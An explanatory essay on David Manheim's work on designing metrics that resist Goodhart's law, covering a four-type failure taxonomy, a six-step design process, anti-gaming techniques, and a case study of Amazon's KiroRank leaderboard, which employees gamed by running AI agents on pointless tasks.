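# Manheim's "Building Less Flawed Metrics": reducing Goodhart's law without escaping it

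## Why rewarded measures fail, and what no design can remove

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018), a working paper by the policy researcher David Manheim, is about the numbers that organizations use to judge and reward people, such as exam results, citation counts and sales totals. A measure describes the state of a system, and it becomes a metric when somebody uses it to make decisions or give rewards. Manheim argues that people then work toward the number, often in ways that don't advance the goal behind it. Part of this failure is inherent in measurement, and no design can remove it. He attributes much of the rest to choosing metrics without asking what they will encourage, and he denies that metrics are "doomed to eventually fail."

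Manheim posted the paper, dated November 2018, to the Munich Personal RePEc Archive, an open repository for economics, that December. This fairly short version described three problems (correlations that collapse, metrics that distort the system they measure, and incoherent goals). It also listed a few desirable properties and some strategies, but gave no procedure for using them. In January 2020 he posted a revision, subtitled *Dodging Goodhart and Campbell's Laws*. It added a fourth problem, the difficulty of getting good measures at all, and extended the desirable properties to include cost, availability and trust. It also added a six-step design process and a discussion of using metrics to diagnose trouble instead of to pay people. The journal *Patterns* published the third version, *Building less-flawed metrics*, as a Perspective in October 2023. This version took many more of its examples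 from academic life and included a case study of the h-index, a score for scientists based on how often others cite their papers.

The 2018 abstract called the problem, in some forms, "unavoidable due to the nature of metrics." The 2023 abstract omits that phrase, and in a summary box in the journal Manheim writes that these problems "can often be avoided." In the body of the 2023 article, he still writes that the correlation between metric and goal weakens "inevitably." The two statements are compatible, because a metric can diverge from its goal without harm to the goal.

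### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets to guide policy. Each bank tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had, until then, the most stable relationship with national income and so with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." In a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Most people now know it in the later wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases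 to be a good measure."

The American social scientist Donald Campbell probably had the idea behind Goodhart's law before Goodhart did. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was the police clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, because each confession improved the department's figures.

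Goodhart described a statistical relationship that breaks down when the rules change, while Campbell described people who manipulate a number to their advantage. Later writers applied both laws to nearly any problem with a target, which makes it hard to tell exactly what a designer should guard against.

### Four ways for a metric to come apart from its goal

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had proposed four types of failure, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives each a simple model. A system can be in any of a set of states. Each state has a true value, G, which the decision-maker (the "regulator") cares about but cannot observe, and a metric value, M, which the regulator can observe. In the basic case, the regulator sets a threshold and accepts only the states whose M is at or above it.

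**Regressional** failure comes from noise. The metric M equals the goal G plus a normally distributed error X. States with a high M tend to have both a high G and a positive error, so their G predictably falls short of M. For example, height and basketball skill are correlated, but the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest people. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental type and write that "it cannot be avoided", because any inexact metric will diverge from the goal at the high end.

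**Extremal** failure happens when selection pushes the system into states unlike those where anyone observed the relationship. In the simplest model, G = M + x up to some value of M, and G = M + y beyond it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, which changes the link between the reading and the damage at the top of the scale. The designer's formula may also have been too simple from the start, with an error too small to notice in ordinary conditions. Suppose (these figures are mine, not the paper's) that the true relationship is G = M − 0.1M², and that all past observations had M between 0 and 1. A designer who assumes G = M will be off by at most 0.1 in that range. But G peaks at M = 5, falls back to zero at M = 10, and is negative after that. Raising M past 5 therefore makes G worse, which noise alone did not do in the regressional model.

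A regulator can run into either of these problems just by choosing among existing states, but **causal** failure requires the regulator to intervene. If a third factor drives both the metric and the goal, and the regulator fixes that factor, only the leftover errors still connect the two. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher whose students take two correlated tests. Teaching general test-taking skill changes one of the causes of good scores on both tests, which probably makes each score a worse guide to the other. The regulator can also intervene at a point between the goal and the metric, or on the metric itself, as when the teacher alters the grades. In either case, the metric can rise with no progress toward the goal. This can happen even if the regulator understood the original relationship, because the regulator's own action breaks it.

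**Adversarial** failure involves other people with goals of their own. In one model, the regulator's metric is M = G + X, and an agent who knows this selects for states where the product of X and the agent's own goal is high. When X is independent noise centred on zero, that product is uncorrelated with the agent's goal across all states. But X tends to be high among states with a high M, so the correlation there is positive, and the regulator's selection for high M serves the agent. In the other main model, the regulator rewards a high M, which adds M to what the agent already wanted, and the agent finds a way to raise M that the regulator had not considered.

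The usual example of a reward going wrong is a bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them, though Manheim and Garrabrant call the story "supposed." A better documented case comes from colonial Hanoi. According to a University of Bonn interview (2023), the French government paid for each rat tail as proof of a dead rat. Soon live rats without tails were running through the city, presumably spared so that they could breed, and some residents set up rat farms.

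These categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally had in mind, as Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a commentary on Garrabrant's earlier version, objects that the regressional type does not feel like something the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful as a category. The first objection seems right, and it means that the one failure Manheim and Garrabrant call unavoidable is also the one least like the monetary targets and the police statistics. Those measures failed because people changed their behavior, so the statement that regressional failure "cannot be avoided" does not cover them.

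### The four causes a designer meets in practice

In the *Patterns* article Manheim leaves the mathematics aside and lists four causes of failure that somebody building a metric could recognize.

Unsuitable data is first on Manheim's list. Designers use data that is easy to collect, but "easy to measure is rarely the same as important." Nutrition researchers have relied on people's own reports of what they eat, which are inaccurate and easy to falsify. The physicist J. E. Hirsch recommended his h-index partly because anyone could compute it quickly from an existing citation database. Convenient data usually has a larger error, which worsens what the taxonomy calls the regressional gap. It can also produce an oversimplified measure that breaks down at the extremes, or one that participants can fake.

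Imperfect correlation corresponds most directly to the regressional and extremal types. Manheim adds the case of a metric that tracks the goal only through something in between, with each such link adding noise. For example, a team might use 100-metre times to judge athleticism when it needs people who can play the sport. Manheim writes that correlation "is not commutative", but it is commutative and not transitive. A can correlate with B, and B with C, without A correlating with C.

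Perverse incentives mostly involve causal and adversarial failures. Suppose a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked. Students will then ask questions even when the questions don't help anyone learn, and the class may end up worse off. Manheim also gives an academic example, in which a researcher whose tenure depends on papers in top journals does better to keep a dataset private for future papers than to publish it.

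The last cause is a goal that is unknown, incoherent or in conflict with itself, and it has no counterpart in the taxonomy. Manheim and Garrabrant classify the ways a metric M departs from a function G that gives every state a true value, so their account doesn't apply if no such function exists. Manheim notes that his other three causes share an assumption with Goodhart and Campbell, that the goal is "both understood and coherent." If two members of a committee have exactly opposite goals, any metric that correlates positively with one goal must correlate negatively with the other, however good the data. Real cases are less extreme. Schools are supposed to prepare students for work, make them curious, turn them into informed citizens and help them lead satisfying lives. These aims are hard to measure, they partly conflict, and the people who set priorities don't often discuss them, which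 helps explain why grade averages and completion rates track them poorly.

### How much damage the unavoidable gap does

The regressional case is simple enough to work through with numbers. The figures here are again an illustration and do not come from Manheim's papers. Suppose that candidates differ on some goal, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the metric equals the goal plus an independent normal error, also with a variance of 1. The metric then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so a candidate two standard deviations above average scores 2.83. How good is this candidate really? The expected goal value is the score multiplied by the goal's share of the total variance:

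expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)) = 2.83 × 1/2 = 1.41

So the candidate will, on average, be only half as good as the score suggests, and this shortfall is certain to appear over many such selections. But 1.41 is still far above the average of 0, and this particular candidate has about a 98 percent chance of being better than average on the goal. Selecting harder doesn't hurt either. A candidate three standard deviations above average scores 4.24 and has an expected goal value of 2.12. The gap between score and goal grows from 1.41 to 2.12, but the expected goal value grows by the same amount, so the candidate with the highest score is still the best choice available.

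Manheim and Garrabrant assert that some gap between metric and goal is unavoidable, and the arithmetic confirms this for any metric with an error in it. People often conflate this with the claim that optimizing a metric must eventually harm the goal, which does not follow and is false in this example.

The gap between a metric and its goal is hard to dispute, since error-free metrics don't exist for the goals people usually care about. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* lists some practical reasons. Journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but that information does not exist yet. A standardized test has a limited number of questions, and peer review has a limited number of reviewers.

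*On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes recent attempts to formalize the law by separating cases where optimizing a proxy (a metric that stands in for the goal) helps the goal from cases where it hurts. In the example above, optimizing the proxy helps because the error is assumed to be normally distributed and unaffected by anything the regulator does. Errors with heavy tails can behave much worse, which matters for the objectives used to train AI systems. The calculation also no longer applies once participants can inflate the error, or the regulator's own intervention cuts the link between metric and goal.

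### Which failures a designer can reduce

A designer can shrink the regressional gap by using a measure with less error, such as an average of several measures. If the error variance in the example drops from 1 to 0.5, a candidate two standard deviations above average scores 2.45 and has an expected goal value of 1.63, so the gap falls from 1.41 to 0.82. Some gap remains as long as the measure contains any error.

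Extremal failure is more tractable, at least in principle, because the designer can stay within the range where the relationship is known to hold, or check the goal independently before going further. Manheim took this view in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, a post from the same year as the taxonomy. He describes regressional and extremal failures there as mistakes of over-optimization that "should be avoidable." He writes that the regressional effect is unavoidable under "unconstrained optimization using a fixed metric," so the remedy is to limit the optimization or let the metric adapt. Limiting optimization is good advice for the extremal case but seems less useful for the purely regressional one. In the example, settling for a candidate one standard deviation above average halves the gap but also halves the expected goal value.

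Reducing causal failure means learning how the metric and the goal are connected, then rewarding something that leads to the goal. Manheim is less confident about this. He argues that causes are hard to work out even with randomized trials, and that a small mistake can do severe harm that is slow to appear. He alludes to the killing of birds in China to protect crops, which overlooked that the birds also ate other pests. Caution helps little in such a case, because people estimate a plan's side effects using the same mistaken understanding that produced the plan.

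To counter adversarial failure, a designer can make gaming less rewarding by keeping the metric secret, randomizing part of it, or deciding part of it only after people have acted. Manheim writes that his guidelines "will not make metrics impossible to exploit," and he doesn't measure how much gaming they would prevent in any of the paper's three versions. The case for them rests on examples and the reasoning above, which show that improvement is possible but not how large it will be.

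Better data, a causal model and a secret formula cannot resolve conflicting goals, because they work only if somebody has already decided what the metric is for. Manheim recommends structured discussion and compromise, which can produce a goal that everyone involved finds acceptable, though it may be nobody's favorite. If the parties cannot agree on a goal, he thinks a metric built on incompatible ones is often worse than doing nothing.

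## Choosing what to measure, and when to revise or drop it

Most of the advice in Manheim's *Patterns* article is about what to do before writing a formula. He arranges it in six steps: understand the system, identify the goals, decide which properties the metric needs, list candidate measures, plan how to use them, and schedule reviews. He doesn't expect every item to apply in every case, and he says the time designers spend should match the metric's importance and the chance that people will manipulate it. They can choose a minor metric simply because it is convenient, as long as they do so deliberately.

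Amazon's KiroRank is a good case for trying out the steps because it failed quickly and in public. A group of employees built it to spread awareness of how AI can speed up work, and it ranked staff by their use of Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. It rewarded heavy use of tokens, the units of text a language model processes, which largely determine what the model costs to run. Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* (2026) reports that staff could earn badges that appeared beside their names in the company directory. Some employees set AI agents to work on pointless tasks to climb the ranking, and Amazon shut it down on May 29 (Lichtenberg, *‘We may be flying blind’*, 2026). Amazon says the dashboard was "not a formal or approved tool" and that its makers never meant to promote AI use for its own sake. The step-by-step diagnosis below is this reference's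 own, not Manheim's or Amazon's.

### Understanding the system

The designer first settles what the system includes, what the metric is for, who will use it and whom it will affect. They also work out what causes what, which Manheim calls causal forethought. He recommends writing down a "theory of change", an account of how each activity is supposed to lead to the goal. For example, rewarding attendance may bring more students to class, but the school may gain nothing if those students sleep or disrupt the lesson.

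Some causal stories are harder to get right. In the 2020 version, Manheim discusses colleges that select applicants by high school grades, which correlate with success at college. Students who take easier classes get higher grades, so the colleges may end up with people who care more about grades than about learning. A college could instead look for applicants who attend study groups, on the theory that interest in a subject makes people study. But students may join these groups because their grades are poor and the subject bores them. If so, the new metric would select against the interest the college wanted.

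In both examples, the metric is connected to the goal only through something in between. Such chains are unreliable because correlation is not transitive. Manheim calls it "not commutative," but he uses the correct term elsewhere in the 2020 version, where he criticizes the "mistaken assumption that correlation is transitive."

Some invented numbers make the point concrete. Suppose that height and basketball skill correlate at a = 0.6, and that skill and coordination correlate at b = 0.6. The correlation between height and coordination must then lie in this range:

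ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) = 0.36 ± 0.64

If height and coordination each have a correlation of 0.6 with skill, their correlation with each other can be anything from −0.28 to 1. Tall players could therefore be less coordinated than short ones, even though both traits go with skill. Each trait accounts for only 36 percent of the variation in skill (the square of 0.6), so the two can account for separate parts of it. They must correlate positively only if these shares add up to more than 100 percent. If the two correlations with skill are equal, each would have to be above about 0.71, which is high for data on human behavior.

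KiroRank depended on a chain of this kind. Employees who use many tokens may well know the AI tools better, and those who know the tools better may well produce more useful software. Even if both links are real, token use may not correlate with useful software. The ranking then weakened the first link by giving employees a reason to use tokens without learning anything.

The ranking may have been informal, but Amazon also put formal pressure on developers to use AI. It had a target for more than 80 percent of them to use AI every week (Tilo, 2026, *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*). The company told staff that token use would not count in performance reviews, but several employees worried that managers watched it anyway (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Mediaweek reported that one employee admitted to cheating after a performance review in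 which a manager said they weren't using AI enough. Amazon also said that it does not track teams' use of AI tools, except to understand cost and efficiency. That is hard to reconcile with Perloff's *How Amazon Tracks Employee AI Usage—and Measures Results*, which cites two people with knowledge of an internal system that tracks how often employees use the tools.

### Agreeing on the goal

In the second step, the designer asks which immediate goals the metric serves and which longer-term goals it affects. Manheim's test is whether these goals are coherent, meaning that they are clear and fit together. When goals are vague, people drift toward whatever they can count, such as the lines of code a programmer writes, which are easier to measure than how well the code performs. Managers may then start to treat the number as the goal itself, a mistake that management researchers call strategy surrogation.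 Some metrics never had a goal. For example, a company may say that it promotes people based on metrics, while its managers use those metrics only when they support a decision already made.

People involved with KiroRank had at least three goals: to make staff aware of AI tools, to get better software, and to keep computing costs down. When Amazon ended the ranking, it announced internally that the ranking had met its goal of encouraging adoption, but employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and waste. Both accounts could be true. Someone who sets up a pointless AI agent still learns how to set one up, so the ranking may have raised awareness while wasting money.

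Manheim concedes that the structured discussions he recommends for conflicting goals are slow and expensive, and don't suit many small problems. A dashboard that a few employees made for their colleagues looks like one of those, so probably nobody would have called a meeting about it. But a short conversation with whoever paid for the computing might have been enough.

### Seven properties, and a conflict between two of them

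At the third step, the designer decides which of Manheim's seven desirable properties, or desiderata, matter most in the particular case. The last column of this table shows how they apply to KiroRank.

| Property | What the designer needs to know | KiroRank |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | How much does it cost to collect the data? | Cheap to compute, but expensive once people ran up tokens to score |
| Availability | Do the data exist already, and do they arrive late? | Good, since the tool generated the data |
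| Immediacy | Does feedback come quickly enough to be useful? | Probably good |
| Simplicity | Do participants understand the metric and what it implies for them? | Very good: more use meant a higher rank |
| Fairness | Does the metric match the goals, without favoring some groups or shifting costs elsewhere? | Poor, since AI helps with some jobs more than others and the company paid for the waste |
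| Trust | Do managers and participants trust each other not to manipulate it? | Poor, since staff doubted what the company told them about reviews |
| Non-corruptibility | Who can alter the data or cheat, and do they have a reason to? | Very poor |

Simplicity and non-corruptibility conflict. A reward motivates people only if they can see how their actions affect it, and then they can also see how to cheat. KiroRank was so simple that employees needed no special knowledge to inflate their scores. A more complicated formula would have been harder to game but less motivating.

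No general rule determines how to trade one property of a metric against another. Manheim suggests that public authorities have a greater obligation to be fair and hard to corrupt, while private businesses often need quick feedback. Metrics for people who can't opt out, such as employees, may need more protection against gaming, and so may metrics tied to large rewards. KiroRank applied to employees, but its formal rewards were only badges, and a designer who considered only those would have underestimated the incentive to cheat.

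### Listing candidates and planning their use

The fourth step is to list possible measures and note how each relates to the outcomes that matter and what it leaves out. Manheim encourages designers to look beyond the obvious data. For example, a website's owners can learn about problems from its access logs without running a survey. New data sources are often the most informative, and participants won't know how to game them for a while, but these sources can also fail in unexpected ways.

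In an October memo to Amazon engineers (*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*), Terkowitz (2026) wrote that long-term outcomes are the best thing to measure, but that they arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends. Amazon had therefore sometimes measured inputs, such as tokens and tool adoption, or counted code changes and reviews. He called these metrics "deeply flawed."

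Amazon had a better metric available. *AWS re:Invent 2025* summarizes a talk in which Eva Knight and Bethany Otto of Amazon's cloud division described a framework that counts "normalized production deployments", or releases of working software. The framework pairs this count with "tension metrics", such as the number of serious problem reports, to keep speed from crowding out quality.

After KiroRank ended, press reports said that Amazon was using a metric called "normalised deployments" to judge its use of AI, but their descriptions of the metric differed. According to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, it measures how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. The Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees* describes it as AI-assisted code that ships. Shipped code is much closer to the goal than regular use, and harder to fake. On either description,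 though, an engineer who ships good code without AI gets no credit.

The fifth step is to plan how to turn the measures into a metric and decide whether to use it to diagnose problems or to reward people. At this stage, designers also do what Manheim calls pre-gaming. Before the metric goes live, they imagine how participants could exploit it, then change the metric or add conditions to the reward. The idea comes from the "pre-mortem", popularized by the psychologist Gary Klein, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why. Manheim warns that people often run these exercises badly, and he also warns against fixing every loophole with another rule. If a school counts a teacher's hours in the classroom, the teacher has less reason to plan lessons or consult colleagues. But if the school then requires set amounts of planning and consultation too, the teacher can no longer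 choose whichever activity would help most.

KiroRank's loophole is easy to see in hindsight, but it was not subtle, and pre-gaming the metric would not have taken long. A designer only had to imagine an employee who wanted a badge but had no useful work for an AI agent.

### Reviewing the metric

Even a good metric tends to go wrong as people and circumstances change, so the final step is to set a date for a review and name the events that would trigger an earlier one. Between reviews, Manheim advises designers to monitor behavior that the metric might distort. A company that pays for sales can watch repeat purchases and customer satisfaction, which should fall if its salespeople become too aggressive. For KiroRank, the obvious warning sign would have been token use growing faster than finished work. Amazon closed the ranking 17 days after the Financial Times reported on the gaming.

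The October memo adds a check of roughly this kind. Tilo reported that it advises managers to look at the lowest tenth of AI adoption to find out why AI isn't helping there, and at the highest tenth to see whether delivery has risen to match. Engineers whose work doesn't benefit from AI should document why, and Terkowitz calls such a result "a finding, not a failing" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). These are sensible ways to learn from a flawed measure.

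But the memo also defends the input metrics, saying they correlate well with the outputs that matter, and it endorses using them "with care and judgement" when engineers think about their careers. It doesn't say whether they count in formal reviews or promotions. Terkowitz acknowledges that the metrics could be harmful if managers used them "as a target instead of a measure." Engineers who read that the metrics are relevant to their careers have some reason to treat them as a target anyway, and if they do, the correlation Amazon has observed so far may not hold.

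### A target with a check on it

Another company that set an output target seems to have done better. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. It counted pull requests, the proposed code changes that a reviewer normally approves before they become part of the product. Pull requests per developer doubled.

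A rise in pull requests alone would prove little, since a developer can split one change into several. But the share of changes that the firm later reverted, or undid, did not rise. At April 2026 levels of AI use, He and colleagues estimate, each developer made about 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests. A developer who rushes out bad code will raise the number of pull requests but probably the number of reverts too, so the revert share is a useful check on the target, and one that KiroRank lacked.

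The check has limits. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, which roughly doubled the load on each reviewer. The firm responded by routing some work around human review and automating part of the reviewing. He and colleagues point out that the share of changes merged is a poor guide to quality when the review process has changed. Reverts depend less on reviewers, since faults are often found after a change is live, but somebody still has to notice them. The evidence gives good reason to think that the extra code was not much worse than the old code, but it doesn't establish that the extra code was worth having.

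### Measuring without rewarding

Designers can use feedback to revise a metric. They can also use metrics to give people feedback without attaching rewards, which Manheim thinks is the better use in most cases. A company could use its performance figures to identify strong and struggling performers, then ask the strong ones to mentor the others instead of paying them a bonus. A measure can be useful in this way without identifying what is wrong, just as a strange engine noise is a very good reason to open the hood even though the driver can seldom tell from it which part has failed.

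It is difficult to keep rewards from being attached to a measure. Manheim gives two examples of measures that other people turned back into metrics, with all the usual failures. Researchers developed and validated a phonics test for six-year-olds in British schools to find children at risk of reading problems, but officials soon began using it to grade teachers and schools. In American health care, insurers decide which treatments to pay for partly by diagnosis. If an insurer covers a drug for panic disorder but not for generalized anxiety, a clinician whose patient can't otherwise afford it will be tempted to record panic disorder. KiroRank suggests that these failures may occur even without a reward, if employees merely suspect there is one.

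### When to drop a metric

Manheim would drop a metric, or never introduce it, when measuring costs more than the improvement is worth, or when the metric distorts behavior more than it helps. He also warns that explicit rewards may attract people who are less suited to the work than those who would have done it anyway, and may discourage people who already care about it. He thinks rushing out a mediocre measurement system is often far worse than having none, though he accepts that people tend not to manage what they don't measure.

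As evidence, Manheim cites a study of Nigeria's civil service by the economists Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger. It covered about 4,700 public projects, using independent engineers' assessments of what each government organization had completed and a survey of how it managed its staff. A one-standard-deviation increase in officials' autonomy was associated with 18 percent higher completion rates, and the same increase in the use of incentives and monitoring with 14 percent lower rates. These are correlations, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of organization that choose to trust their staff. Manheim concludes that autonomy works better and is incompatible with extensive measurement and accountability systems. The claim of incompatibility seems too strong. The findings count much more against close monitoring and incentives than against measurement, and Rasul and Rogger could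 compare the organizations only because engineers had measured the results.

The historian Jerry Muller, author of *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), and the economist and writer Daniel Davies go further, arguing that attempts to get metrics right have a poor record. If so, a designer who promises that the next metric will be better deserves some suspicion. Manheim agrees with much of this. He borrows Muller's term "metric fixation" and quotes his remark that "Not all problems are soluble, and even fewer are soluble by metrics." But he argues that the failures come largely from metrics nobody thought through, so they are weak evidence about carefully designed ones. His process can also end in abandoning the metric.

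This answer is reasonable, but it would be stronger if Manheim provided a record of successful metrics built with the six steps. Amazon is an awkward example for him. According to People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates*, its retail division had cited Goodhart's law by name in an internal document and tracked employee sentiment alongside AI use. In the same document, the division told teams to "set clear adoption and engagement targets." Manheim could fairly reply that knowing the law is no substitute for the work of designing better metrics, but the critics could reply that they would expect organizations to know the law and still skip that work.

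## Making a metric harder to game

KiroRank rewarded a single number that every employee could see and could raise without limit. Manheim describes seven features that help a designer avoid these weaknesses. Diversification and aggregation replace one measure with several. Secrecy, post hoc specification and randomization make it harder to know in advance what will be rewarded. Soft metrics use human judgment, and limiting maximization removes the reward for ever-higher scores. Most of these features have drawbacks, usually a loss of clarity or fairness.

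### Diversification

Diversification means using several measures of a goal instead of one. Manheim argues for it mainly because people have a reason to neglect whatever a metric leaves out. A school judged half on reading and half on arithmetic, for example, could benefit from cutting science, art and physical education. Even a crude measure of a neglected subject, such as the hours spent in art classes, makes the school less likely to drop it completely.

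Averaging several measures also shrinks the regressional gap, but how much it helps depends on whether their errors are related. In the earlier example, a candidate two standard deviations above average on a single measure had an expected goal value of 1.41. Suppose the designer instead averages n measures, each with an error variance of 1, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. (The figures are again an illustration, not Manheim's.) The error in the average then has this variance:

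v = (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

A candidate two standard deviations above average on the new metric has an expected goal value of 2/√(1 + v), which would be 2 if the measures were perfect.

| Number of measures | Expected goal value, independent errors | Expected goal value, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 1.79 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 1.61 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 1.63 |

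Averaging four measures with independent errors raises the expected value from 1.41 to 1.79. If the errors correlate at 0.5, four measures give only 1.57, and adding more never raises it above 1.63, the value that two measures with independent errors give. Averaging cancels the errors specific to each measure but leaves the error they share. A designer therefore gains more from adding one measure that goes wrong for different reasons than from adding ten of the same kind.

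Like the single-measure example, this calculation accounts only for noise, and people who respond strategically can defeat diversification. Manheim points out that testing students in more subjects achieves nothing if they cheat on every test. Such cheating adds a similar error to every score, so averaging doesn't remove it. The extra tests also take up class time and encourage teachers to teach to them. The designer must also protect each new measure against gaming, and participants may find it harder to decide what to work on.

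Diversification can also make managers less likely to mistake a measure for the goal, an error called strategy surrogation. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, ran two experiments on this error and found that managers were more prone to it when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than when it depended on several. This supports Manheim's advice, although he cites the paper when discussing the error, not when arguing for diversification. It is weaker evidence that diversification reduces gaming, because a manager may know that a measure is imperfect and exploit it for that reason.

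### Aggregation

Aggregation combines several measures into one score. Designers can instead report the measures side by side, but a single score makes it easier to compare and reward people. Manheim thinks aggregation is also useful when the people in charge disagree, since each side can include a measure it cares about. When nobody is sure what causes what, spreading the reward over several measures limits the damage from any one mistake. If the measures require different kinds of behavior, participants will find it harder to inflate them all at once.

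The designer still has to choose the weights. Manheim writes that an extra measure can sometimes help even if it is less well correlated with the goal, and in the example above, whether it helps depends on the weights. Suppose the designer adds a second measure with an independent error variance of 3 to the original one, whose error variance is 1. A plain average of the two has an error variance of (1 + 3)/4 = 1, so the second measure adds nothing. If the designer gives the better measure three times the weight, the error variance falls to 0.75 and the expected goal value rises from 1.41 to 1.51. To get this benefit, the designer needs at least a rough idea of how reliable each measure is.

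A single score can also hide what matters. Manheim cites an analysis by Liebowitz and Kelly of rankings of American states' schools, in which some states that did worse overall did better for every group of students. In an invented example, 80 percent of state A's students come from richer families and score 80, while the rest score 60, for an average of 76. In state B, only 20 percent come from richer families. They score 85 and the rest score 65, for an average of 69. Both groups score higher in state B, but its average is seven points lower. This is called Simpson's paradox, and the remedy is to report the groups separately.

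Manheim notes that complexity makes a score harder to game but also makes gaming harder for the designer to detect. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how American law schools gamed the ranking in the magazine *U.S. News*, which combined several indicators with published weights. Schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores and created make-work jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. Although the ranking was both diversified and aggregated, the schools knew the formula and could work on its components one at a time.

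### Secret metrics

People can't easily game a metric they don't know. If they understand the goal, their best strategy is to pursue the goal itself. Exams work this way, because students know the subject but not the questions. Keeping a metric secret doesn't reduce noise, and it requires a clear goal, since students who didn't know the subject of an exam wouldn't know what to study.

Secret metrics tend to become known over time. Each time people receive a reward, they learn something about what earned it, so a metric that gives frequent feedback is difficult to hide. In the 2020 version, Manheim notes that the managers who run the system may also leak the details if their own superiors judge them by the results, or if participants persuade them to. He therefore recommends secret metrics mainly for a single use, after which the designer changes them, as schools do when they write new tests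 each year. Even then, students who know the usual types of question have an unfair advantage.

### Post hoc specification

A designer can also wait until people have acted before setting the metric's final formula. Participants then can't aim at that formula, even if the measures behind it are simple and public, and the designer can ignore or penalize any gaming discovered by then.

Whoever makes the final choice of metric may use it to justify a decision already made or to favor friends. Manheim considers unfairness, real or perceived, the main drawback. His solution is to leave only a small part of the metric undecided. For example, an employer could publish a list of measures in advance and say that an outside party will set the weights at the end of the year, or drop any measure that people seem to have gamed. Employees then have less reason to inflate a particular number, but they also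 wait longer for feedback, which makes the reward less effective.

### Randomization

Randomization leaves part of the metric, usually the weights, to chance. Manheim argues that this makes gaming harder and, on average, less rewarding. The designer can also randomly assign different weights to different groups and compare the results, which is a good way to find out whether a metric works. But random weights match the goal less well than carefully chosen ones, and people may find them confusing or unfair.

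Ederer and colleagues analyze this idea in a mathematical model. An employer wants a worker to put similar effort into two tasks. The worker finds one of them easier, and only the worker knows which. If the employer announces equal pay for both, the worker does only the easier task. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't solve the problem if each one pays a fixed, known rate for each task. The employer can instead promise to toss a coin to determine which task earns the higher rate. A worker who dislikes risk will then spread effort across both tasks so that their pay depends less on the coin toss.

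In the simplest case, the losing task earns nothing. As long as the worker does some of both tasks, the difference in effort between them is:

effort gap = ln(λ) / (rβ)

Here λ is how difficult the harder task is for the worker relative to the easier one, r is the worker's aversion to risk, and β is the rate of pay. Suppose the harder task is 20 percent more difficult (λ = 1.2) and β = 1. If r is 1, the model gives an effort of 0.31 on the easier task and 0.12 on the harder one. If r is 4, the efforts are 0.23 and 0.19, which are nearly equal.

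The model supports Manheim's claim that uncertain weights can reduce gaming, but only under some conditions. A worker who doesn't mind risk ignores the coin and does only the easier task, so a lower average reward for gaming is not enough on its own. Workers who do mind risk want higher pay in return. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open scheme is better for the employer if the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker isn't averse enough to risk, or if the employer doesn't care enough about balance. Randomization does best when the worker only slightly prefers one task and strongly dislikes risk.

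The model also covers an employer who looks at the results before choosing which task to pay more for, which is a form of post hoc specification. The employer does at least as well this way as by tossing a coin to choose the task, because the more a worker concentrates on one task, the less likely that task is to earn the higher rate. But the model doesn't address the unfairness that worries Manheim, because nobody in it chooses the weights to help a friend.

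### Unpredictable inspections in Chile

*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a field experiment that tested unpredictable inspections during Chile's September 2015 ban on selling hake, an overfished species. Inspectors from the national fisheries agency confiscated the fish and fined sellers they caught $200, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers randomly assigned 106 groups of market vendors to predictable inspections (39 groups), unpredictable inspections (44) or no inspections (23). Undercover shoppers then tried to buy hake at the markets.

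Unpredictable inspections reduced the chance that a stall had hake for sale by 19 percentage points, compared with markets that had no inspections. Predictable inspections reduced it by 6 points, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two schedules was significant (p = 0.036). This is good evidence for randomization, although the agency varied the timing of inspections and not the weights in a formula. The unpredictable schedule was also more expensive, since inspectors had to be on call for longer.

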